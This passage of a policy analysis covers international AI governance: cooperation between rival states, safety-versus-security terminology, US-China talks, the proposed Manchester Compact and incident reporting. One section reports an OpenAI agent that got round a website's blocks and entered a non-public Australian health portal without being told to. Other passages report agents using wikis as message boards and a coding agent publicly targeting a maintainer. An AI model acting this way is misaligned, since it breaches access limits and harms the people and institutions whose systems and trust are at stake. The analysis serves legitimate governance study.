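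| Protocols and best practices | Unlikely, because they record what everyone knows | Low if negotiators avoid sensitive subjects | No access to AI systems, though a country may favour its own companies |
| Infrastructure, such as shared software and computers | Possible, because general tools have many uses | Depends on whether it builds on existing national systems | A rival could misuse the computers or plant a backdoor |
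| Evaluations | Possible if testers share elicitation techniques | High for cyberattacks, low for false or biased content | Greatest in joint tests that give access to models |

Bucknall and colleagues judged the first two kinds of work easier for rivals than the other two. Verification means checking from outside whether a state or company is keeping a commitment. It might confirm that a developer trained a model on the data it declared, without revealing anything else about the model. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries similarly let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution.

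Protocols are safer because they mostly put existing knowledge into an agreed form. Two governments could agree on what counts as an "AI incident" and which incidents to report without showing each other a model. Evaluations are harder to share because the techniques used to elicit a model's capabilities may also improve it in ordinary use. The instruction to "think step by step", for example, began as a way to get better answers, and some developers have since built it into their products.

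The ranking is an expert judgement based on reasoning and historical cases, and does not compare the benefits of each kind of work. It also covers only research, and a government might help design a device that measures how much computing power a data centre uses, then refuse to let foreigners install one. Bucknall and colleagues do not advise against cooperation on evaluations, and they think work on the reliability of tests may carry little risk.

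Their reasoning nevertheless suggests that the new mandates leave a security institute with less to offer a rival, even if both governments want to talk. Tests for biased content are among the evaluations that rivals could share most safely, but the British institute stopped working on bias. It has expanded its cyber research, although cyber tests can reveal how a country protects its own networks.

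### One Chinese word for safety and security

The two governments could also agree on a text but understand it differently, because Chinese normally uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* (*Not All anquan Is the Same*), introduces the problem with the British renaming. The institute's old and new English names suggest different work, but a translator following the usual Chinese practice would call it the "AI *anquan* institute" both times, so a reader in Beijing would see no change.

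Zhao, a researcher at Wuhan University, gives an example of what engineers can miss as a result. A developer claims that its self-driving car has a response to every hazard the developer has identified. An attacker could undermine this claim by bypassing the check on software updates and installing a forged update that changes how the car perceives its surroundings. If the review documents refer only to *anquan* problems, reviewers may ask whether the list of hazards is complete but forget to ask for evidence that the car rejects forged updates.

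Translators from Chinese into English face the opposite problem, because they have to choose between "safety" and "security". Bucknall and colleagues describe the Chinese companies' commitments as "safety-focused", but the title appears in their reference list as "Artificial Intelligence Security Commitment". Both translations are defensible. An American official who saw only the second might assume that the companies had promised to stop hackers, and overlook any promises about accidents.

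In a joint text, the choice of word could change what each government has to do. Suppose the United States and China promise to report serious "AI security incidents", and the Chinese version uses *anquan*, which means both safety and security. A model in an American laboratory then breaks into a Chinese company's server during a test, against its developer's instructions. Chinese officials could expect a report because *anquan* covers accidents. American officials could reply that it was not a security incident because no hostile person was involved.

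In academic and engineering writing, Zhao proposes translating "security" as *anbao*, which suggests guarding and protection, and reserving *anquan* for "safety". He would keep the official names of existing laws and standards, many of which use *anquan* for security, and add the English term in brackets where a word first appears. Diplomats could avoid the difficulty more simply by listing the events they mean, such as the theft of a model or an attack that nobody ordered.

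The ambiguity of the word "security" may sometimes be useful. American officials who dislike the phrase "AI safety" could sign a text about security while their Chinese partners understood the word more broadly. But such a text would be least reliable after an accident, when the two governments would have to decide whether it applied.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Official talks between the United States and China have produced few public commitments. The United States sent technical experts to a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings calls a mismatch. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control.

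Trump and Xi agreed to new government talks on AI during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session took place in September as part of the two countries' trade negotiations. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, had expected negotiators to start by defining basic terms such as "frontier model".

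At their Washington summit later that month, the two presidents agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, found that both governments' statements mentioned the channel. The White House used the term "SI incidents", for "super intelligence", which avoided the choice between "safety" and "security". But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Defining the incidents is the kind of work that Bucknall and colleagues consider relatively safe for rivals to do together.

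Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has led the talks for the United States. His department also helps run the classified tests of American models, so he may know more about their dangers than an ordinary trade negotiator. On 10 November he said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If they do, China will discuss such testing with the United States while remaining outside the Network.

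The arrangement is fragile because it is tied to trade. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. If a dispute over chips or tariffs led either government to suspend the talks, the incident channel might also weaken at a time when the risk of misunderstanding was high.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said in an interview that the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action that uses AI. He also called Chinese models "dangerous" and said attackers were using them (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The article includes no results from the formal dialogue planned for November and no information on whether the incident channel was working.

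### The United Nations and the Manchester Compact

China already has a place in the United Nations' work on AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an international scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both are limited to non-military uses, so neither covers the military questions that Trump and Xi discussed. The panel can give governments a common account of the evidence by assessing existing research, but it does not test models or inspect developers.

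China also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Asia Times. Those countries may come to rely on Chinese advice about AI risks instead of the Network's.

Britain will try to bring both powers into one agreement when it chairs the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. The G20 includes China and eight of the Network's ten members, all except Kenya and Singapore. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four aims:

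- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

Only the last aim mentions misuse. Burnham's central principle is that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", and he is particularly concerned about AI that improves itself without human direction. He described the compact as an agreement on "AI safety", although he relies on an institute with "security" in its name. He asked the institute to publish a letter on the growing risks, offered its expertise to other countries and promised it would publish details of proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December. The institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations",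 according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on preventing loss of control but needs the United States and China to take part. In public, China looks more willing than the United States. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, eleven days before Burnham's announcement, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety. Burnham could make the compact easier for Trump to accept by presenting it as a set of principles, but a government could then ignore it without breaking a legal duty.

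Burnham's list includes the aim of independent checks but does not require the experts to come from another country, so China and the United States could each accept it and use its own experts. That would avoid most of the risks Bucknall and colleagues describe, but neither government would have much reason to trust the other's results.

"Human control" may be as ambiguous as *anquan*. Xi, Bessent and Burnham have all supported it, but Bessent's account of the Shenzhen agreement is about military action, while Burnham is mainly concerned with how companies develop AI. Requiring an officer to approve every missile launch would satisfy the agreement as Bessent describes it, but would not give anyone control over a model that was improving itself in a company's data centre.

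## Which functions could an international network or agency take on?

The Manchester Compact would need someone to carry it out. If developers promise to report incidents quickly, some office has to receive the reports and decide which other countries to warn. Independent experts who check developers also need tests that governments accept. The Network does a little of this work now, and a new agency could do more.

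How much either could do depends partly on the "security turn", the shift of the British and American bodies towards national security and deliberate misuse. It makes some cooperation harder and some easier. Four questions help to predict which:

- Does the work need secret information, such as a working cyberattack?
- Does it need access to models that developers have not released?
- Could rival countries use the results to improve their own models or attacks?
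- Does anyone need legal power to make a company or a government cooperate?

A few willing governments can start at once on functions that need no secret information, unreleased models or legal powers, and that rivals could not gain from. Functions that involve secret information are limited to partners with secure systems, and those that involve unreleased models depend on developers' consent. If rivals could gain from a function, governments have a reason to hold back. Functions that need legal powers have to wait for legislation or a treaty.

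### When is it worth working together?

An easy task may still not be worth an international effort. Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, identified four factors that give governments a reason to cooperate:

- Cross-border effects: a model that runs in one country can do harm in another.
- Regulatory arbitrage: a developer can move to a country with weaker rules.
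- Uneven capacity: some governments cannot test models or respond to incidents by themselves.
- Interoperability: if national rules don't match, a developer may have to run much the same test in ten slightly different ways.

They applied these factors to nine policy areas and found strong benefits from cooperation in five: model evaluations, incident monitoring, risk management, oversight of companies that supply computing power, and ways of showing where content came from. The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, records of where training data came from, the distribution of AI chips, and work against bias.

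By this ranking, bias, the subject that Britain removed from its institute, is one that countries can handle alone with relatively little downside, though that does not make it unimportant. *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary by the Centre for Future Generations, one of the organisations behind the study, recommends national rules or a lighter form of international coordination for the four weaker areas.

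Cooperation also has drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues list slow negotiations, less national sovereignty and fewer chances for countries to try out different rules. A category such as "model evaluations" covers tasks as different as running a school mathematics test that is open to anyone and using an unreleased model to attack a simulated hospital. The table therefore applies the four questions to narrower functions. Its last column shows whether the judgment about the security turn is based on events since 2025 or on inference.

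| Function | Secret information? | Unreleased models? | Gain for rivals? | Legal powers? | Effect of the security turn | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement methods | No, apart from some elicitation techniques | No | Small | No | Little difference | Evidence |
| Technical standards | No | No | Commercial advantage for the countries that shape them | Only to enforce them | Hinders | Evidence of American aims; inference about the effect |
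| Testing of released models | For some weapons and cyber tests | No | Some | No | Helps with foreign models, hinders with American ones | Evidence |
| Incident definitions and reports | Not for definitions; sometimes for reports | Only if the incident involves one | Small | For compulsory reports | Hinders if an "incident" needs an attacker | Inference |
| Threat and vulnerability exchange | Yes | Sometimes | Large | No | Helps close allies, hinders wider sharing | Evidence for allies; inference for others |
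| Pre-deployment testing | Often | Yes | Large | Not while companies agree | Helps national testing, hinders joint testing | Evidence |
| Research on misalignment and loss of control | Rarely | Sometimes | Some | No | Little difference in Britain, unclear in the US | Evidence for Britain only |
| Help for states with little capacity | No | No | Small | No | Probably hinders | Inference |
| Inspection | Yes | Probably | Large | Yes | Little difference | Inference |

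### Methods, standards and help for other states

Measurement methods are the easiest to share. The Network completed its testing guide, based partly on an American draft, more than a year after the British and American institutes changed their names. Their shift toward security evidently did not prevent this work. Evaluators have to keep a few cyber testing techniques secret, but they can agree on most of a method without revealing them.

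Technical standards are more contentious, because buyers and regulators can require companies to follow them. The obstacle is commercial rivalry more than fear of attack. According to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026), countries that get others to recognise shared frameworks could gain disproportionate influence and turn regulatory alignment into "soft power". Howard Lutnick's instruction to ensure American dominance of international standards fits that description. It gives other governments a reason to distrust American drafts, although there is no public case of a standard failing because of it.

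Thurnherr's distinction between assessing risk and deciding how much of it to accept could limit such disputes. Each country may want to make that decision for itself, but governments can still discuss the evidence about how likely an event is and what its consequences would be. For example, Japan and the United States could use the same method to estimate the chance that a model helps a criminal break into a bank, and then set different limits.

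Helping states with little capacity takes money and staff more than secret information. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) points to shortages of internet access, computing power and machine learning expertise, and suggests that international bodies could help with education and infrastructure. A security institute has some reason to provide this help, since attackers can use badly protected computers in one country to reach another. But it may choose its partners based on how much it trusts them, and many of the states that most need help are not close allies.

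The evidence for that effect is weak. Kyle promised in 2025 to share the British institute's research "with our allies", yet the institute later accepted grant applications from around the world. The Network still has only ten members, but it might have grown just as slowly under the old names.

### Testing before and after release

Because anyone can buy access to a released model, or download it if it is open, several institutes can test the same one without special permission, as the Network's members did in their joint exercises. The shift toward security gave the American center a reason to publish reviews of Chinese models and, from mid-2026, to say less about American ones.

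Other members could fill part of that gap. The White House told its own center to stop publishing, but that instruction does not bind the institutes in Singapore or Japan. If both tested the public version of a leading American model and released the scores, a hospital in Nairobi could learn more about the model than the US government now publishes. The institutes would need enough money to run the tests, and they would still know little about how the model behaves without its safeguards.

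Pre-deployment testing is much harder to share. National testing grew under the American center's security mandate, but in September 2026 the White House interrupted Britain's early access to new models. If US officials were unwilling to let their closest testing partner see a model at the same time they did, they are very unlikely to offer it to ten governments.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects companies to prefer a joint arrangement to giving several institutes different forms of access and answering the same questions repeatedly. One institute could run a test that the others had helped to design, then report only whether the model passed. The other governments would have to trust that institute.

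### Research, warnings and inspection

The shift to security harmed research on misalignment and loss of control less than many people expected. In Britain it grew, and other governments helped fund the British grant programme, so countries can already pool funding for research that is labelled as security. Thurnherr notes that research that makes AI systems safer also makes them more reliable, so some risk of helping rivals remains. It is unclear how much the American focus on "demonstrable risks" limits similar research in the United States.

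The institutes' shift toward security helps most with sharing warnings about threats and software flaws, which the Five Eyes countries can already exchange through secure channels. Most members of the Network are outside that alliance, but an international body could still send them a list of software to repair.

Before governments can exchange reports of AI incidents, they have to agree on what an incident is. Thurnherr lists some of the questions, including how much damage an event must do to count and what it means for an AI system to "cause" it. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes an international system of risk categories modelled on the scale that governments use to rate nuclear events. A common scale could help officials in different countries judge quickly whether a report is urgent. Governments do not need secrets or legal powers to agree on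 a scale, but a security mandate could lead them to count only attacks as incidents.

Inspection requires rivals to share secrets, grant access, trust each other and accept legal powers, all of which make cooperation hard. The nuclear experience suggests that inspection depends on a treaty, regardless of what an institute is called.

### The agent that looked for health statistics

In June 2026 an AI agent broke into an Australian government website, although nobody had told it to attack anything. OpenAI was using an internal model to answer questions about Australia as part of an evaluation. The website blocked some of the information the agent was looking for, and the agent got round the blocks. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it "didn't accept no for an answer" (ABC News, *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says*, 2026).

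The agent reached non-public files on a portal for statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The information it saw included health statistics and internal file names.

The warning took much longer than the break-in:

- 18 June: the agent entered the portal, according to White, in *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach*.
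- August: OpenAI discovered the breach during a review of "misaligned model activity".
- 10 September: OpenAI told the Australian government by writing to a general email address, as Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, reports.
- 23 September: Albanese told the public.
- 28 September: OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

Australia therefore waited twelve weeks for a warning. OpenAI said it had spent part of that time checking the facts. The government was also partly to blame. Its own systems had missed the breach, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that emails and text messages showed delays within the government.

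Agents also affected other countries. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed its agents had used wikis, including a German one, as message boards. Later in September, OpenAI disclosed unexpected activity on several American government websites, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals how its AI agents went rogue on US government websites* (2026).

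Canada's place in the case is less certain. Euronews' *Rogue AI agents tried and failed to hack US and Canadian government* (2026) describes failed attempts to hack US and Canadian government websites. The evidence pointed to Google and OpenAI agents, but researchers could not confidently say who was responsible.

### How serious was it?

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. The procedure has three possible results: "escalate" if countries need to coordinate, "alert" if they should share information or offer support, and "discard" if no joint action is needed.

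Most incidents are classed as "escalate" only if they cause severe harm and spread across borders. Three kinds get that classification immediately, even if nobody has been hurt: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; the escape or theft of a model's weights; and a developer's loss of control. Gomez and colleagues took this idea from international health rules, which require governments to report any case of smallpox without waiting for an epidemic.

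They tried the procedure on ten incidents. In one, an AI coding agent investigated and publicly targeted a software project's maintainer who had rejected its contribution. The procedure rated this "alert". The Australian breach would probably get the same rating, since the known harm was small but the failure could recur elsewhere.

The result would become "escalate" if officials decided that OpenAI had lost control of the agent. For at least six weeks, the company did not know what the agent had done, but nothing public suggests that it could not have stopped the agent. Official definitions of loss of control differ, so two governments could follow the same procedure and reach different results.

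The procedure also groups incidents with a common cause. The events in Australia, Germany and the United States might look more serious together than any did alone. But officials could group them only if somebody had received all the reports, which is a strong argument for having an international body collect them.

Existing laws were poorly suited to the case. Gomez and colleagues found that the EU's AI Act and a Californian law, SB 53, mostly require reports only after harm occurs. The Californian law also sets high thresholds, such as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage. One exception covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat controls, but the Australian agent is known only to have bypassed a website's blocks. Based on the public facts, the breach would probably not have met these tests.

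The procedure is new and has had little testing. Ten incidents cannot represent every danger, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have judged differently.

### Who could investigate and warn others?

Judging by published mandates, no international body was responsible for investigating the case and warning other countries. The Network works on measurement and cannot require a company to answer questions. The new United Nations panel assesses research but does not inspect developers. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September covers only their two countries, and they have not explained which incidents it includes.

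National bodies could do some of the work. The British institute has the skills to study the agent's behaviour, as it did after its own tests went wrong, but it would need OpenAI's cooperation. The American center is the government's main contact for companies like OpenAI, but its position would be awkward because Lutnick also told it to protect American technology from burdensome foreign regulation, and Australia was about to propose new rules.

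The EU AI Office has more legal power than either institute. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the EU code OpenAI signed sets reporting deadlines but does not cover this kind of event. The Five Eyes cyber agencies could quickly warn Australia, Canada and the United States, but they would have no duty to tell Germany, which is outside the alliance.

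OpenAI partly filled the gap itself. On 16 September it released six reports and published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how it will track, investigate and disclose such behaviour. The reports are useful, but OpenAI decides what goes into them. Gomez and colleagues argue for compulsory reporting because developers usually see a danger first and have the least incentive to report it.

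Australia responded with national measures. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) examined reporting duties, criminal law and cooperation between agencies in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. The government backed 18 recommendations in November, according to *Australia Moves to Tighten AI Oversight After OpenAI Security Incident* (Ofonagoro, 2026). *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government plans to create an AI safety regulator and make AI companies report hacks.

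The review's title calls the event a "cyber incident", although no hostile person was involved. Australian officials could therefore use cyber security procedures for an unintended harm while planning a "safety" regulator to prevent more of them. Safety and security work are easier to combine after a computer breach than after a medical error, because cyber agencies already know how to investigate break-ins.

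But Australian law alone cannot ensure that Canada or Germany gets a warning. An international body could, at low cost, keep a list of officials who receive reports at any hour, provide a short standard form, and have each member promise to forward reports that concern another country. None of this requires access to an unreleased model. These measures would have spared OpenAI the search for an email address. However, a developer could still delay reporting unless national law set a deadline.

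Compensation would be a separate problem. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) finds that rules on responsibility and liability for AI harm across borders remain underdeveloped. If the agent had damaged hospital records in three countries, the victims might not have known where to claim compensation, even if they knew which company was to blame.

### Three views of the security turn

One view is that the turn toward security leaves governments with little to share except methods. The Network has recently produced a testing guide but no new joint exercise, and American cyber tests are secret, both of which fit this view. But some of the secrecy has other causes. Thurnherr would have withheld results for unreleased models from the Network even if they weren't classified, partly because developers have commercial secrets to protect.

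Others see security as a better basis for cooperation, because governments face a common threat and so have a reason to spend money. Belfield wrote in 2024 that national security concerns had driven governments' rules for advanced AI, and he thought important states largely agreed that the technology could threaten national security. The Five Eyes warning, Britain's agreement with Canada and the extra £120 million for the British institute support this view, though most of the new money and testing has gone to national bodies. The common threat can also come from AI without a hostile operator, as with the agent in Australia, whose actions led a government to plan a new regulator.

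A third view is that names matter much less than law and access. Canada's institute has "safety" in its name and can use the Five Eyes channel, while France's has "sécurité" and cannot. Britain's institute was called a security institute both before and after it lost early access to American models. This view explains pre-deployment testing and inspection better than the other two, because an institute's name does not give a foreign government access to a developer's computers.

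The "security" label works less well for incident reports. Officials who think of AI as a security problem may write a reporting law that covers only attacks and leaves out accidents. The American order of June 2026 shows how much a definition can exclude, since it covers cyber abilities but not biological weapons.

### From a network to an agency

A network can begin quickly and let each member decide how much to do. The Network formed six months after the Seoul statement, without a treaty, but its members made few firm promises. A treaty-based agency could have its own staff, a regular budget and rules that bind its members. It would take longer to create, and governments would find its rules harder to change if they proved wrong.

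Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues that a network could grow into an agency. His proposal, which he wrote in September 2024 and posted online in 2025, has four institutions:

1. National regulators would oversee the largest training runs, those that use more than about 10²⁶ calculations.
2. An International AI Agency would set common safeguards, check compliance and help more countries benefit from AI.
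3. A Secure Chips Agreement would stop its members from exporting large numbers of the most advanced chips to countries that did not follow the agency's rules.
4. The United States, its allies and companies would train the most advanced models together.

The chips would give countries a reason to join. Belfield compares the agreement to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which supports the work of the IAEA. AI chips become outdated within a few years, so a country could not stockpile them and then ignore the rules. But Dennis and colleagues rated chip distribution among the areas where international governance has lower or mixed benefits. Belfield also warns of smuggling, tension with China and resentment among excluded countries.

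He expects the agency to develop in five phases. The table compares them with events up to December 2026.

| Phase | Belfield's plan | Situation in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The institutes test a new generation of models | Britain and the United States do this, partly in secret |
| 2 | The Network sets up ways to share data, research and information | A common testing guide, but no published system for confidential results |
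| 3 | Governments agree on safeguards at AI summits | No common safeguards; Britain and the US did not sign the Paris declaration, and Britain now proposes the Manchester Compact |
| 4 | A body checks whether companies keep their promises | No international body has this task |
| 5 | Auditors begin trial inspections of data centres | No public sign of a trial |

Belfield proposed an agency that would harmonise national rules, but those rules have weakened since he wrote. He relied partly on President Biden's order on AI, which President Trump has since repealed. The United States, home to the leading developers, now has little national law for an agency to harmonise.

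The plan also assumes that better models will continue to need much more computing power. Belfield says his scenarios would be "much less motivating" if developers found far more efficient methods or could spread training across many sites. Inspectors who counted chips might then miss a dangerous model.

His agency also might not include all the main powers. He thought an agency of American allies was more likely than one with China, because of general hostility, the chip controls and fears of spying. An agency of allies could set rules for many leading companies, but not for the Chinese developers whose open models people download around the world.

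*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an alternative that would need less intrusive inspection. An international organisation would certify whether a country's regulatory system met common standards, much as international aviation bodies assess countries, and national regulators would deal with the companies. Governments might find that easier to accept than foreign inspectors in a data centre. But the organisation could hardly certify a country whose developers can refuse to submit their models.

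Many specialists have moved away from the idea of one central body. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) used the history of other international regimes to examine the benefits and drawbacks of such a body. Interest in a single agency rose in 2023, but the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, found that it had faded within a year. AI's problems were too varied and relations between governments too difficult, so many people expected several overlapping institutions instead. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* reaches a similar conclusion and expects networks to remain the main way to coordinate.

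A network and a treaty can also divide the work. A network suits testing methods and research, which change quickly and need few legal powers, while a treaty suits a duty to warn, which is most useful when a government or company would prefer to stay silent. The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is a precedent for such a duty.

A small treaty of this kind would have done more for Australia than inspections of data centres. Belfield suggests that inspectors might check randomly chosen chips to see whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring equipment. They could have found no tampering at OpenAI and still not known that an agent had entered a Medicare portal. OpenAI's own records showed the entry by August, but no rule required anyone to tell Australia.
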